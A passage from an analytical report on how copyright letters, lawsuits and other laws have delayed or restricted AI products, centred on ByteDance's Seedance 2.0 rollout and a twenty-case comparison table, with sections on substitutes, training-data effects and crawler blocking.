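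Even those numbers are rough. They would be too low if ByteDance chose mid-March after the letters arrived, because the plan would already include some time for building filters. They would be too high if the model was not ready for a large foreign audience, and there is some evidence that it wasn't. On 4 March, CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that ByteDance had published prices for business customers but still restricted the model to internal use and a first group of invited firms, even in China. Hollywood had no obvious reason to care whether a Chinese advertising agency got access in March or April, so ByteDance was probably also short of computing power or still testing.

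The safeguards are better evidence that the letters mattered, because ordinary capacity problems would not have produced them. ByteDance said it had tested the model with its intellectual property staff and an outside partner that tried to break the protections. It then launched with filters for characters and a ban on uploading real faces, which matched the studios' and performers' complaints fairly closely.

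It is harder to say why Americans had to wait longer. The United States is the easiest place for a studio to sue and has statutory damages, which would explain why ByteDance tried the filters elsewhere first. However, The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) notes that India was also missing from the first countries, and calls both countries ByteDance's most complex regulatory markets. Letters from Hollywood don't easily explain India's absence.

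When ByteDance began releasing Seedance 2.0 abroad, it was unclear whether the company had settled anything with the studios, according to a news report carried by Black Belt News Network. The US release came 132 days before the memorandum. ByteDance seems to have decided that filters made the risk acceptable, and the studios did not stop the release.

### What the safeguards took away

The ban on real faces is the broadest restriction. No CapCut user could make a video from a picture or clip that contained a real face. That ruled out animating a wedding photograph or a portrait of a dead grandfather, and a director could not upload a picture of an actor even if the actor had agreed. Performers had objected to fake videos of themselves, and banning all real faces was the simplest way to stop those videos.

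Sora had shown that a narrower rule was possible by letting users appear in videos if they consented. But such a rule requires checking that the person consenting is the person in the picture. Similarly, OpenAI banned voice cloning for everyone instead of working out who had permission.

If Robinson really made the Cruise and Pitt clip from two lines of text, a ban on uploads would not have stopped it. To stop such clips, ByteDance needs to block names in prompts or inspect the finished video. CapCut says it does both, checking results before users see them, and that it also blocks unauthorised use of film characters.

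People can get around the filters. The Next Web cites tests in which people found prompts that produced characters or faces close enough to remind viewers of the originals. Image generators have the same threshold problem, but it is probably worse in video, where a character can also be recognisable from a walk or a voice. The studios still gained a good deal, because a fan who once got Darth Vader by asking for him now has to work to get something similar.

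ByteDance also added three labels to each video: a visible watermark, an invisible one that should survive editing, and a record of the video's origin in C2PA, a format other services can read. The labels help studios trace clips but don't restrict what users can make. Hollywood probably had less influence on the labels than on the filters, because EU rules that would require AI companies to mark their output were due to take effect in August 2026.

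The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries* reports that ByteDance's cloud division, BytePlus, offered the model to businesses in more than 100 countries with the same restriction on faces. Approved customers, however, could choose from over 10,000 virtual people or use real people who had given explicit permission. The face ban was therefore strictest for ordinary CapCut users, who had no approval process. CapCut described the ban as a limit for the initial rollout but did not say when it would end.

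### American business customers

The United States was not on BytePlus's list of more than 100 countries, and The Decoder wrote that it was unclear whether Americans would ever get the model. But CapCut made it available to US users on 7 April, and two days later fal, a company that sells access to other companies' models, began offering Seedance 2.0 to developers in any country.

fal's *Seedance 2.0 API* now offers versions that run entirely on American servers and are open to every account. Customers still need separate approval to use faces or extra intellectual property. Another American company, the start-up Higgsfield, builds no models of its own and sells access to Seedance alongside Google's Veo and others, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*. An American advertising agency can therefore use the model, whether or not BytePlus will sell it directly.

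For businesses, the American lag is close to nothing if it is measured from the general opening of the API in China. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) reports that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's Chinese cloud arm, fully opened the API only on 14 April. fal's customers had started using the model five days earlier. Invited Chinese firms had been using it for a month or more by then, since at least early March. The lag is 56 days or minus five, depending on which Chinese date is compared with the American one.

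### The memorandum with the Motion Picture Association

ByteDance and the association announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August 2026, 178 days after the association's letter. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters report, says the memorandum covers the Seedance video models and the Seedream image models. It applies to the services that offer them, including TikTok, CapCut and ByteDance's creative app Dreamina, and to the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States.

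The companies did not publish the details. In a statement quoted by TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, Rivkin said the two sides had worked for several months on protections and would keep strengthening them. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, called the arrangement a framework for continued collaboration. Neither statement mentions payment, retraining or a licence for characters.

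The memorandum seems to have made little immediate difference to users. ByteDance had launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, and TheWrap reports that it already had the stronger protections. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers was similar, as it mostly committed the company to filters it was already running. The studios gained a point of contact and a promise that is awkward to break. They may have less power to enforce it than the music publishers do, since a judge approved the publishers' agreement and a memorandum of understanding often isn't a binding contract.

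It also leaves Disney's complaint about training unresolved, at least publicly. Nothing the two sides announced suggests that ByteDance removed the studios' films from its training data. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says that the new model, Seedance 2.5, can make 30-second clips in one pass, twice as long as its predecessor could, from up to 50 reference files.

Disney did make a separate deal in August with TikTok, a sister service of Seedance, which Disney had threatened six months before. *消息称字节Seedance海外收入占比已达50%* (杨, 2026) reports that the deal lets creators make new videos with characters and clips from hundreds of titles, including Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*, starting in the United States. The videos can appear on TikTok and on Disney's own streaming service. Disney had earlier expected to offer licensed fan videos through Sora, but OpenAI dropped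 out before the TikTok deal.

Meanwhile, Seedance now earns as much abroad as in China. TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026) cites a person close to ByteDance's cloud business, who said that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months. 杨 credits the agreements with Hollywood for this growth. They may have reassured some corporate buyers, but the six months began in about May, well before either deal and just after ByteDance had opened its API and reached American customers. OpenAI had also shut down the Sora app in April and told developers that the API would close in September, so film-makers and advertisers who had been using Sora needed another supplier.

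## How well lawsuits predict the length of a delay

The studios' letters delayed Seedance 2.0's release in the first countries outside China by about ten days. Universal's settlement with Udio has kept downloads switched off for more than 13 months. No systematic study of legal pressure and AI releases exists, so forecasters have to generalise from cases as different as these.

The table covers twenty products, up to 5 December 2026. The days to each change run from the suit, letter or public complaint, except for Sora 2, where they run from the launch.

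| Product and year | Trigger | What changed | Days to the change | Days until it ended | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle 2 read-aloud, 2009 | Authors Guild's alert | Publishers could switch it off for any title | 15 | Still in force | None strong |
| Audible Captions, 2019 | Suit | Only a small pilot survived | Up to 35 (interim order), 196 (final order) | Still in force | Transcription errors |
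| Ross, 2020 | Suit | The product closed | About 270 | No return | Ordinary shortage of money |
| GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Suit | Nothing clearly due to the suit | – | – | – |
| Llama and books, 2023 | Suit | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Browse with Bing, 2023 | No public threat | OpenAI switched it off | – | 86 | Unreliable test feature |
| Claude and lyrics, 2023 | Suit | Anthropic promised to keep its filters | 442 | Still in force | Filters already running |
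| ChatGPT and news, 2023 | Suit | A filter on recited text, but no lost feature | Unclear | – | OpenAI's other copyright disputes |
| Sky voice, 2024 | Johansson's lawyers | OpenAI withdrew the voice | 4 | No return | None strong |
| Lovo, 2024 | Suit | Bankruptcy | About two years | No return | Larger competitors |
| Claude and pirated books, 2024 | Suit | A $1.5 billion payment, but no lost feature | – | – | – |
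| Udio, 2024 | Suit | Downloads ended | 492 | 402 so far | Shortage of money |
| Suno, 2024 | Suit | Capped downloads, retired models | 801 | 93 so far | Cost of running old models |
| Midjourney video, 2025 | Suit | A block on studio characters | 7 | 56 | None strong |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Disney's letter | Disney characters disappeared | Up to 12 | No return announced | Child-safety scandal |
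| Sora 2 characters, 2025 | Predictions of suits | A promise of opt-in controls | 3 | The app closed first | OpenAI may have planned it |
| Gemini and YouTube, 2025 | Disney's letter | Videos removed, then prompts refused | Days for videos, weeks for prompts | No return announced | None strong |
| NotebookLM, 2026 | Suit | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Seedance 2.0, 2026 | Studios' letters | Filters, a ban on real faces, a later foreign launch | 40 | About 10 for the launch; the filters remain | Shortage of computing power |
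| Grammarly Expert Review, 2026 | Press criticism, then a suit | The feature closed | Days | Redesign promised | Public anger |

### Lawsuits that changed nothing

In twelve of these cases, the lawsuit came before any change. Users lost something in six of them, sometimes for only a few weeks, as with Midjourney's video block.

Half is far higher than the rate for AI copyright suits in general. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 US suits, which *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (beSpacific, 2026) dates to 5 May. The count comes from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which keeps a running map of the suits. Its *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) had reached 139 by 31 August. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight more in November.

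The August map of 139 suits includes all of the twelve except Audible. Users lost something in five of those eleven, or about 4% of the 139. That rate is unfair to the plaintiffs, because more than half of the 139 suits were less than nine months old and few cases produce anything that quickly. An older group is a better test. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Master List of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024) had 46 suits by the end of June 2025, including all five, which gives a rate of 11%.

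Both percentages are probably too low, because some of the other defendants may have changed their products without announcing it. The count of 139 cases is also inflated, because the blog counts each case separately even after a court merges it with others. One YouTube company, Ted Entertainment, accounts for seven of them. The map also includes suits against the pirate library Anna's Archive and the musicians' union's suit against Warner, though neither defendant is an AI company.

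GitHub Copilot is the longest-running example of a product that carried on as before despite a lawsuit. A group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, whose Codex model also writes code. Heather Meeker's *AI Copyright et al. Litigation Scoreboard* dates the suit to 3 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release. Both tools were trained on millions of projects on GitHub, and the programmers said the tools reproduced that code without crediting anyone. Their claims relied on the federal law against removing the credits attached to a work, and could have cost the companies a lot of money.

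Judge Jon Tigar dismissed that claim, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) on 16 September 2026, nearly four years after the complaint. The appeal covered only part of the lawsuit. Judge Eric Miller accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm and so could sue. But he held that Copilot and Codex write new code that never had any credits, so there was nothing for them to remove. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped the credits during training, but the judges refused to consider this because the programmers had raised it too late. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, Mullin (2026) welcomed the result in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*.

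In 2023, GitHub added a tool that shows users where public code matching Copilot's suggestions comes from. It had announced the tool two days before the complaint, so the suit can't have prompted it. The threat of a suit might have, because Matthew Butterick, one of the programmers' lawyers, had already said publicly that he was investigating Copilot.

### Selection bias

Suits like the one against Copilot rarely make headlines, but journalists quickly notice when a popular feature disappears. This skews any list of cases, including the table, toward those in which a feature disappeared.

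Suppose rights holders send 100 letters and 20 of them work. Suppose also that journalists report 16 of the 20 successes, because users complain when a feature vanishes, but only 8 of the 80 failures. A reader who collects the 24 reported cases will find that two thirds of those letters worked, though only one in five of all the letters did. Nobody knows the real numbers, because a company that ignores a letter has no reason to publish it.

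Lawsuits also fail to predict some delays. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from singing, and Google limited MusicLM, before anyone had publicly threatened either company over the feature. Both restrictions are visible only because the companies released the rest of the product. A start-up that read about Udio last autumn and dropped its plans for a music generator would have no product to list in the table, and its delay might never end.

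The average length of the delays is also misleading. Only three of the delays and restrictions in the table have ended, after about 10, 56 and 86 days. Their average of 51 days is a poor forecast because it leaves out every restriction that is still running, including one that has lasted 17 years on the Kindle. Statisticians call these unfinished durations censored. No company in the table appears to have lifted a restriction that lasted longer than 86 days. If a feature has been missing for three months, it is probably safer to expect a long absence than an imminent return, though three cases are very little evidence for a rule.

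### Possible predictors

Threats look much more effective than lawsuits. In seven of the cases, a company acted on a letter, a public complaint or the expectation of a suit, and it acted within 40 days every time. Even if those seven were a random sample, a perfect score would not prove much. The lowest true success rate that would still produce seven successes in a row at least 5% of the time is

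$$p^{7} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.65$$

The sample is not random, because a failed letter often leads to a lawsuit, as Disney's letter to Midjourney did. Including that letter and the ones Audible ignored, the total is seven companies out of nine.

A better predictor is whether users got something the rights holder could recognise as its own. That was true of twelve products, where the material was a book's text, a song's words, a character, a name or a voice. For nine of them, the company changed something within about six weeks. The exceptions are Claude's lyrics, which Anthropic was already filtering, NotebookLM, whose maker denies the resemblance, and Lovo, which went bankrupt about two years after the voice actors sued. Cases that rested mainly on training had very different outcomes. Meta changed nothing, Anthropic paid, and Ross closed after about 270 days. Udio and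 Suno took 492 and 801 days to restrict downloads. This fits the expectation that output claims change features quickly and training claims lead to payments first, but that expectation is based on many of the same cases, so they can't confirm it independently.

A defendant's size does little to predict how quickly it makes concessions. Amazon, OpenAI and Google all made concessions within days or weeks, probably because each had little to lose by giving up one voice or a few characters. Size matters more for how bad the outcome can get. The two companies that disappeared, Ross and Lovo, were both small, and no large company in the table lost a whole product to a lawsuit. Small companies also depend on investors, who have reason to fear being sued themselves. Record companies sued the backers of the file-sharing service Napster, who settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated nine-figure sum,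 according to *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015).

The effect of a defendant's presence in the plaintiff's country is harder to test because nearly all the defendants have American customers or offices. ByteDance, which had TikTok and CapCut to protect in the United States, negotiated with the studios, while MiniMax, which has less there, disputes the court's jurisdiction. Two companies are too few to support a conclusion. A defendant can also gain time by contesting jurisdiction even where it clearly does business. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario on 28 November 2024, and according to Heather Meeker, the province's appeal court rejected OpenAI's objection to jurisdiction on 13 November 2026, almost two years later.

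Licences haven't shortened delays so far, even though they give companies a way to bring features back. Browse and Midjourney's video characters both returned without a licence, the first after OpenAI fixed it and the second after Midjourney loosened its filter. Where rights holders did agree to license, as with Udio and Suno, the terms included new limits, and OpenAI closed Sora before its licence from Disney took effect. A licence on offer seems to predict what the restriction will look like better than when it will end. It also doesn't reliably prevent lawsuits. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks news publishers that have signed licences and those that have sued, and publishers were still filing suits in November.

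When a filter is easy to add, companies almost always make changes quickly. Character.AI could delete a set of characters and OpenAI could remove a voice without changing the underlying model, so both could act before their legal disputes were settled. But Midjourney's filter was as easy to remove as it was to add, so an easy filter makes a change more likely but doesn't ensure that it lasts.

These predictors overlap. A filter is an option only when the complaint concerns outputs, so the table can't separate the effect of an easily added filter from that of a recognisable copy. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for every predictor. Six predictors would therefore require at least sixty products whose users lost nothing, and the table has six.

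### Delays from other laws

Europe offers a useful comparison, because companies there have held back finished AI products over laws that have nothing to do with copyright.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it 28 days later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. That May, Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries but left out the European Union, where the Irish privacy regulator wanted more information. Google released Bard in the EU 64 days later. Meta shelved its European assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts, and launched a limited version 279 days later. Apple kept Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for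 the largest platforms. The features reached Europe 154 days after the American release.

Privacy and competition law delayed whole products for one to nine months. Legal pressure from rights holders has usually removed much less at a time, such as one voice or one company's characters. But all four European delays ended, while most of the copyright restrictions are still in place. A likely reason is that a regulator can tell a company what would satisfy it. Italy's authority gave OpenAI a list of measures and a deadline at the end of April. A judge deciding on fair use doesn't tell the defendant in advance what changes would be enough, and a studio that objects to the use of its characters has no reason to allow it again without payment.

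The European figures should be read with the same caution as the copyright ones. Apple's European release also added several European languages, which would have taken time regardless of the law. Apple was also in dispute with the European Commission over the Digital Markets Act, so it had an incentive to blame the Act for the delay. Meta's 279-day delay includes however long it took to build a product that wasn't trained on Europeans' posts.

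Privacy law, competition law or translation is more likely than copyright to explain a gap between an American and a European release. OpenAI and Suno do not appear to have withdrawn their services from Germany because of GEMA's suits against them, the two largest copyright cases in Europe.

### Cablevision and Napster

The best statistical evidence about copyright rulings and new technology predates generative AI and measures investment, not release dates. In 2006, the American cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that stored recordings on the company's servers instead of in customers' homes, and television companies sued. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Supreme Court OKs Cablevision's "Remote" DVR*, a judge's injunction stopped the launch in March 2007 and an appeals court reversed the ruling in August 2008. The injunction therefore accounts for about 17 months of delay,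 though Cablevision's opponents continued the case until the Supreme Court declined to hear it in June 2009.

The appeal mattered to other companies too, because any service that stored customers' files online might have faced the same claim. Lerner and Rafert asked whether venture capitalists then put more money into cloud computing, meaning services that run on remote servers. They collected 2,009 investments in 243 companies between 1995 and 2010 and compared the United States with the EU, where the ruling did not apply. Their basic model was

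$$\text{Share}_{r,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{US}_r + \beta_2 \text{After}_t + \beta_3 (\text{US}_r \times \text{After}_t) + \theta X_{r,t} + \varepsilon_{r,t}$$

The share is the fraction of a region's venture investment in information technology that went to cloud companies in a given quarter. *US* equals 1 for the United States, *After* equals 1 from the quarter of the appeal ruling onward, and *X* covers economic growth and broadband use. The coefficient *β*₃ measures how much more the American share rose after the ruling than the European one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes steady differences between the two regions and changes common to both.

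Average quarterly investment in American cloud companies rose 41%, from $131.0 million to $184.7 million. In the EU it rose 27%, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. Using regressions, the two economists estimated that the ruling, together with opposite rulings in France and Germany, brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

A simpler calculation gives a much smaller estimate. If American investment had grown by 27%, like Europe's, it would have reached about $166.5 million a quarter. The actual figure was about $18 million higher, or roughly $180 million over the ten quarters, which is one-fourth of the lower published estimate. The regressions use shares of all technology investment, and total investment changed a lot around the financial crisis, which may explain some of the difference. European investment in the comparison is also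 tiny, so one or two large deals could shift the result.

Other evidence supports the direction of the effect, if not its size. The shares of 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected over the day of the appeal ruling and the day after. After French judges ruled against the online recorder Wizzgo in 2008, it shut down and similar French services stopped immediately. But the investment data from France and Germany are weak evidence. French cloud companies received no venture money in the three years before the Wizzgo ruling and about $0.45 million a quarter afterwards. They fell behind the rest of the EU, but hardly because investors withdrew money.

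A trade group for computer and communications companies, which stood to gain from the conclusion, helped fund the study, and the study's two economists acknowledge that they could not measure the overall effect on society. Their findings still fit what happened to Ross, which blamed the lawsuit for its failure to raise money. The findings also help explain why the threat of a lawsuit can matter long before a ruling, since the venture investors the economists spoke to had feared suits over services that merely stored customers' own copies.

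Michael Carrier, a law professor, reached a bleaker conclusion in *Copyright and Innovation* (2012). He interviewed 31 executives, founders and investors in technology and music about the years after Napster lost in court in 2001, and they described a collapse in funding for new digital music services. Interviews can reveal projects abandoned before launch, which a list of withdrawn products would miss. But the interviewees were recalling events from about a decade earlier, in which some had lost money or companies, and Carrier had no comparison group. In the same years, the dot-com crash also cut funding for companies with no connection to music.

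Neither study shows that the next AI copyright ruling will delay any particular feature. Investors put more money into Suno while record companies were suing it, and its valuation more than doubled between November 2025 and June 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Carrier's account of music start-ups after Napster, unless today's investors expect the AI companies to win or settle cheaply.

### Slow courts

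Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown, thinks the slow pace of litigation has already helped AI companies in the copyright cases. In the first months of 2026, the *New York Times* case moved from docket entry 1,082 to 1,266. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. A judge who might have stopped a small experimental industry in 2023 now has to consider what a ruling would do to a large part of the economy. By 6 November, Judge Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*) and had not yet ruled on fair use.

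The usual precedent is Viacom's lawsuit against YouTube, which accused the site of profiting from users' uploads of its programmes. YouTube won at first, an appeals court revived the case in 2012, and the companies settled before a final judgment. In Law360's *Attys Worry OpenAI IP Row Will Drag On Amid AI Policy Push* (2024), Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that courts calm down, and that the delay helped YouTube because public anger had faded and people had come to accept the site by the time of the appeal.

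There are problems with applying this to AI. YouTube changed during the lawsuit, particularly by letting copyright owners find their videos and block them or earn money from them, which may have made the judges more sympathetic. It also had Google's money. Ross's lawsuit was slow too, and the company had been closed for more than four years when it first lost on fair use. Slow litigation helps a defendant that can keep selling its product in the meantime, and hurts one that runs out of money or needs permission to launch. Cablevision had to wait 17 months because the injunction came before its launch.

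Wilf-Townsend similarly concedes that nobody can tell in advance who will benefit from slow courts, since a hospital unsure of its liability may avoid AI tools until the rules are clear. That seems too pessimistic for copyright, where the effect of delay usually depends on facts known when the complaint is filed. Delay probably changes nothing for users if the product is already on sale and its maker is rich, but the delay itself restricts access if the product has yet to launch or its maker needs new investors.

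Delay can also hurt a rich defendant, because it gives the plaintiffs time to find more of their works in the training data, as the record companies did with Suno. The longer that case lasts, the less likely a judge is to shut Suno down and the more the company may have to pay.

### Making a forecast

If a film studio complains to a large AI company about a new video tool that draws the studio's characters, the company will probably act within about six weeks, on the evidence so far. It will probably block those characters and leave the rest of the tool alone. If the studio objects only to the training, users will probably notice nothing for at least a year. The main exception is a small company that needs money, which may accept a licence on harsh terms or close.

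Predicting how long a block will last is close to guesswork. The Kindle restriction has lasted 17 years and Midjourney's block lasted eight weeks, though both began with a quick response to a complaint about outputs. The Midjourney case suggests that the length may depend on what the company gains by lifting the block, which outsiders rarely know.

Better forecasts would need the release dates that companies had planned for features before any letter arrived. Court disclosure sometimes reveals such plans, and companies could publish them years later with little harm to themselves. Researchers could also apply Lerner and Rafert's method to AI features when Stein rules on fair use, by comparing how quickly companies release text, image and music tools in the United States and elsewhere before and after the ruling. They would need to record now which products they will count.

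## Whether a restricted capability spreads by other routes

Americans got Seedance 2.0 almost eight weeks after Chinese users did. In the meantime, anyone in the United States who only wanted a short, realistic clip could use Google's Veo or OpenAI's Sora. The product was late, but the ability to make such clips was not. One company's release dates therefore give only an upper limit on how long people went without an ability. Counting every supplier gives

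$$L_{\text{ability}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(t_{\text{product}},\ t_{\text{rival}}) - t_{\text{start}}\bigr)$$

where *t*_start is the date on which users would have had the feature without the legal threat, *t*_product is the date they got it, and *t*_rival is the date on which another supplier first offered something comparable. If a rival was already selling it, the delay is zero.

Whether a rival's product is comparable depends on what the user wanted. Someone who needs calm piano music will accept thousands of different tracks, but a child who asks for Elsa won't accept another princess.

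### Rival companies

When Udio stopped downloads in October 2025, Suno continued to offer its subscribers unlimited downloads for another ten months. Mureka was also a good alternative, since its V9 model had practically tied with Suno's v5.5 on instrumentals. ElevenLabs was already selling cloned voices when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's Sky voice, and ChatGPT kept four other voices. Midjourney continued to draw Disney's characters after Gemini stopped.

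Video users had more to lose by waiting, because Seedance 2.0 was near the top of its field. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives scores from two rankings in which people choose between clips without knowing which model made them. On Arena AI, Seedance 2.0 had a preliminary score of 1,460 for video made from text, and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 had a preliminary 1,444. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means viewers would prefer Seedance about 52% of the time. Artificial Analysis put HappyHorse ahead in three of its four categories. Seedance led the fourth, animating a picture with sound, by 91 points over Skywork AI's SkyReels V4, enough to win about 63% of comparisons.

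Alibaba's HappyHorse came too late to be a substitute while Americans waited for Seedance. It entered the rankings in early April, when it was still in a closed test, and CapCut brought Seedance to Americans on 7 April. If the studios had delayed Seedance for six months, HappyHorse would probably have replaced it for most purposes.

### Models that people have already downloaded

Open-weight models offer another route, because developers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Several appeared in 2025, before Udio stopped downloads. Alibaba released the video model Wan 2.1 in February and the image model Qwen-Image in August. In May, ACE Studio and StepFun released ACE-Step, which makes songs with vocals, and Resemble AI released Chatterbox, which clones a voice from a short sample. These models need suitable hardware and some technical skill, and they probably trail the best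 commercial services, so they are more a fallback for enthusiasts than a replacement for Suno.

A lawsuit against Suno threatens its revenue, its investors and the service it has to keep running, but an injunction against the developer of a downloadable model does not bind a stranger who saved a copy to his computer last year. The rights holder would have to find that person, prove infringement, and collect damages from someone who may have little money. Record companies tried something similar after Napster, taking legal action against about 35,000 people over five years. They gave up the campaign in 2008, when file sharing was still common.

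Rights holders have more influence before a model is released. The National Library of Norway led a project that trained language models on Norwegian text, and its partners planned to publish the versions that excluded publishers' books and newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that some rights holders demanded that their agreements be reinterpreted once they saw the results. The project then held back those models and published replacements whose training data left out about a billion words of newspaper text. The replacements performed about as well.

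Websites that host files also respond to complaints. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the Pile, a large public collection of training text, was subject to takedown notices. The notices did not affect models that people had already trained on it. But legal pressure can still stop the next version, and a model that nobody updates falls behind.

### Training without pirated books

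If courts restrict training itself, rival companies would not offer a way around the restriction, because they would all face the same rule. The delay would then depend on how good a model a company can build from the data it is allowed to use.

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested six models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, the pirated collection that several lawsuits mention. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, hid one name in each and asked the model to supply it. In a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, for example, the answer was "Grover".

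A model might do better on Books3 titles simply because they are better known. To get round this, Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication. Books3 has a great many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, probably because the pirates were busiest in certain years. The method has two steps:

$$\text{Books3}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Share}_{t(i)} + u_i, \qquad \text{Accuracy}_i = \gamma + \delta\,\widehat{\text{Books3}}_i + v_i$$

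The first equation predicts whether book *i* is in Books3 from the share of Books3 published in the same year. The second relates the model's accuracy to that prediction, and *δ* is the effect of being in Books3.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 2.8 percentage points on an average score of about 12%, a relative gain of 23%. GPT-4o gained 21%. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 7% to 9%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed no measurable gain. Gains were larger for obscure books than for popular ones, presumably because fewer websites quote or summarise them.

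Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the test measures memorisation, which has little to do with translating or summarising. The objection seems right. Leaving a book out of the training data removes some of a model's knowledge of that book, but the study provides very little evidence of other effects.

Even the narrower result is uncertain. Jia and Nagaraj took the text of every test book from Library Genesis, which OpenAI acknowledges using as a source of books to train GPT-3.5. Some of the comparison books may therefore have been in GPT-3.5's training data too, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Publication year could also matter in other ways, since readers have had less time to write online about a book from 2022.

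### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

Website owners can object without hiring a lawyer. They can use a file called robots.txt to specify which parts of a site may be read by crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Obeying the file is voluntary.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 sites behind three widely used collections of training text. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers the most. Among the top sites of one collection, those with 25.9% of the text restricted them, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's.

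Earlier research reviewed in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that restrictions on AI crawlers kept growing after the first rush, but more slowly. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% completely barred OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 34.2% barred it, including 55% of those with a record of accurate reporting but under 4% of those with a poor one. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tracked robots.txt files from September 2023 to May 2025 and found that reputable news sites kept updating theirs while misinformation sites mostly did not.

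Copyright is only one reason for a site to block AI crawlers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, on how many pages each crawler fetched for every visitor it sent back. Google's search crawler fetched about 14, OpenAI's 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. A site owner who pays for servers and earns money from advertising has good reason to block OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, whoever owns the text.

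Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. A year later it announced that from 15 September 2026 it would also block training bots from pages with advertisements by default, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*. But it dropped a plan to block Google's main crawler from sites that refuse training, which could have removed those sites from search results. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse training. Their refusal now becomes a rule in robots.txt, which Microsoft's Bing plans to follow from early 2027.

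Losing pages from sites that bar AI crawlers has so far done little measurable harm to models. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and removed every page whose site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the full collection and one on the reduced one, each on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Over ten standard tests, the model trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8 and the one trained on the full collection averaged 42.5.

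The reduced model's lead comes entirely from one test of questions with two possible answers, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without that test it trails by about 0.3 points, which is still negligible. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference, apparently because other sites republish the same articles and facts.

Medicine was an exception. When Fan and colleagues added the blocked medical pages back late in training, scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on a biomedical research test and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a public health and science test. The full model also did better on facts from tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately misleading claims. These results come from small models trained on equal amounts of text. A large developer that has nearly run out of text would also have less to train on, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model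 size.

Blocks also work slowly because they don't erase old copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages now closed to the crawler that collected it. They also found no decline in the educational quality of newly collected text.

### Training only on permitted text

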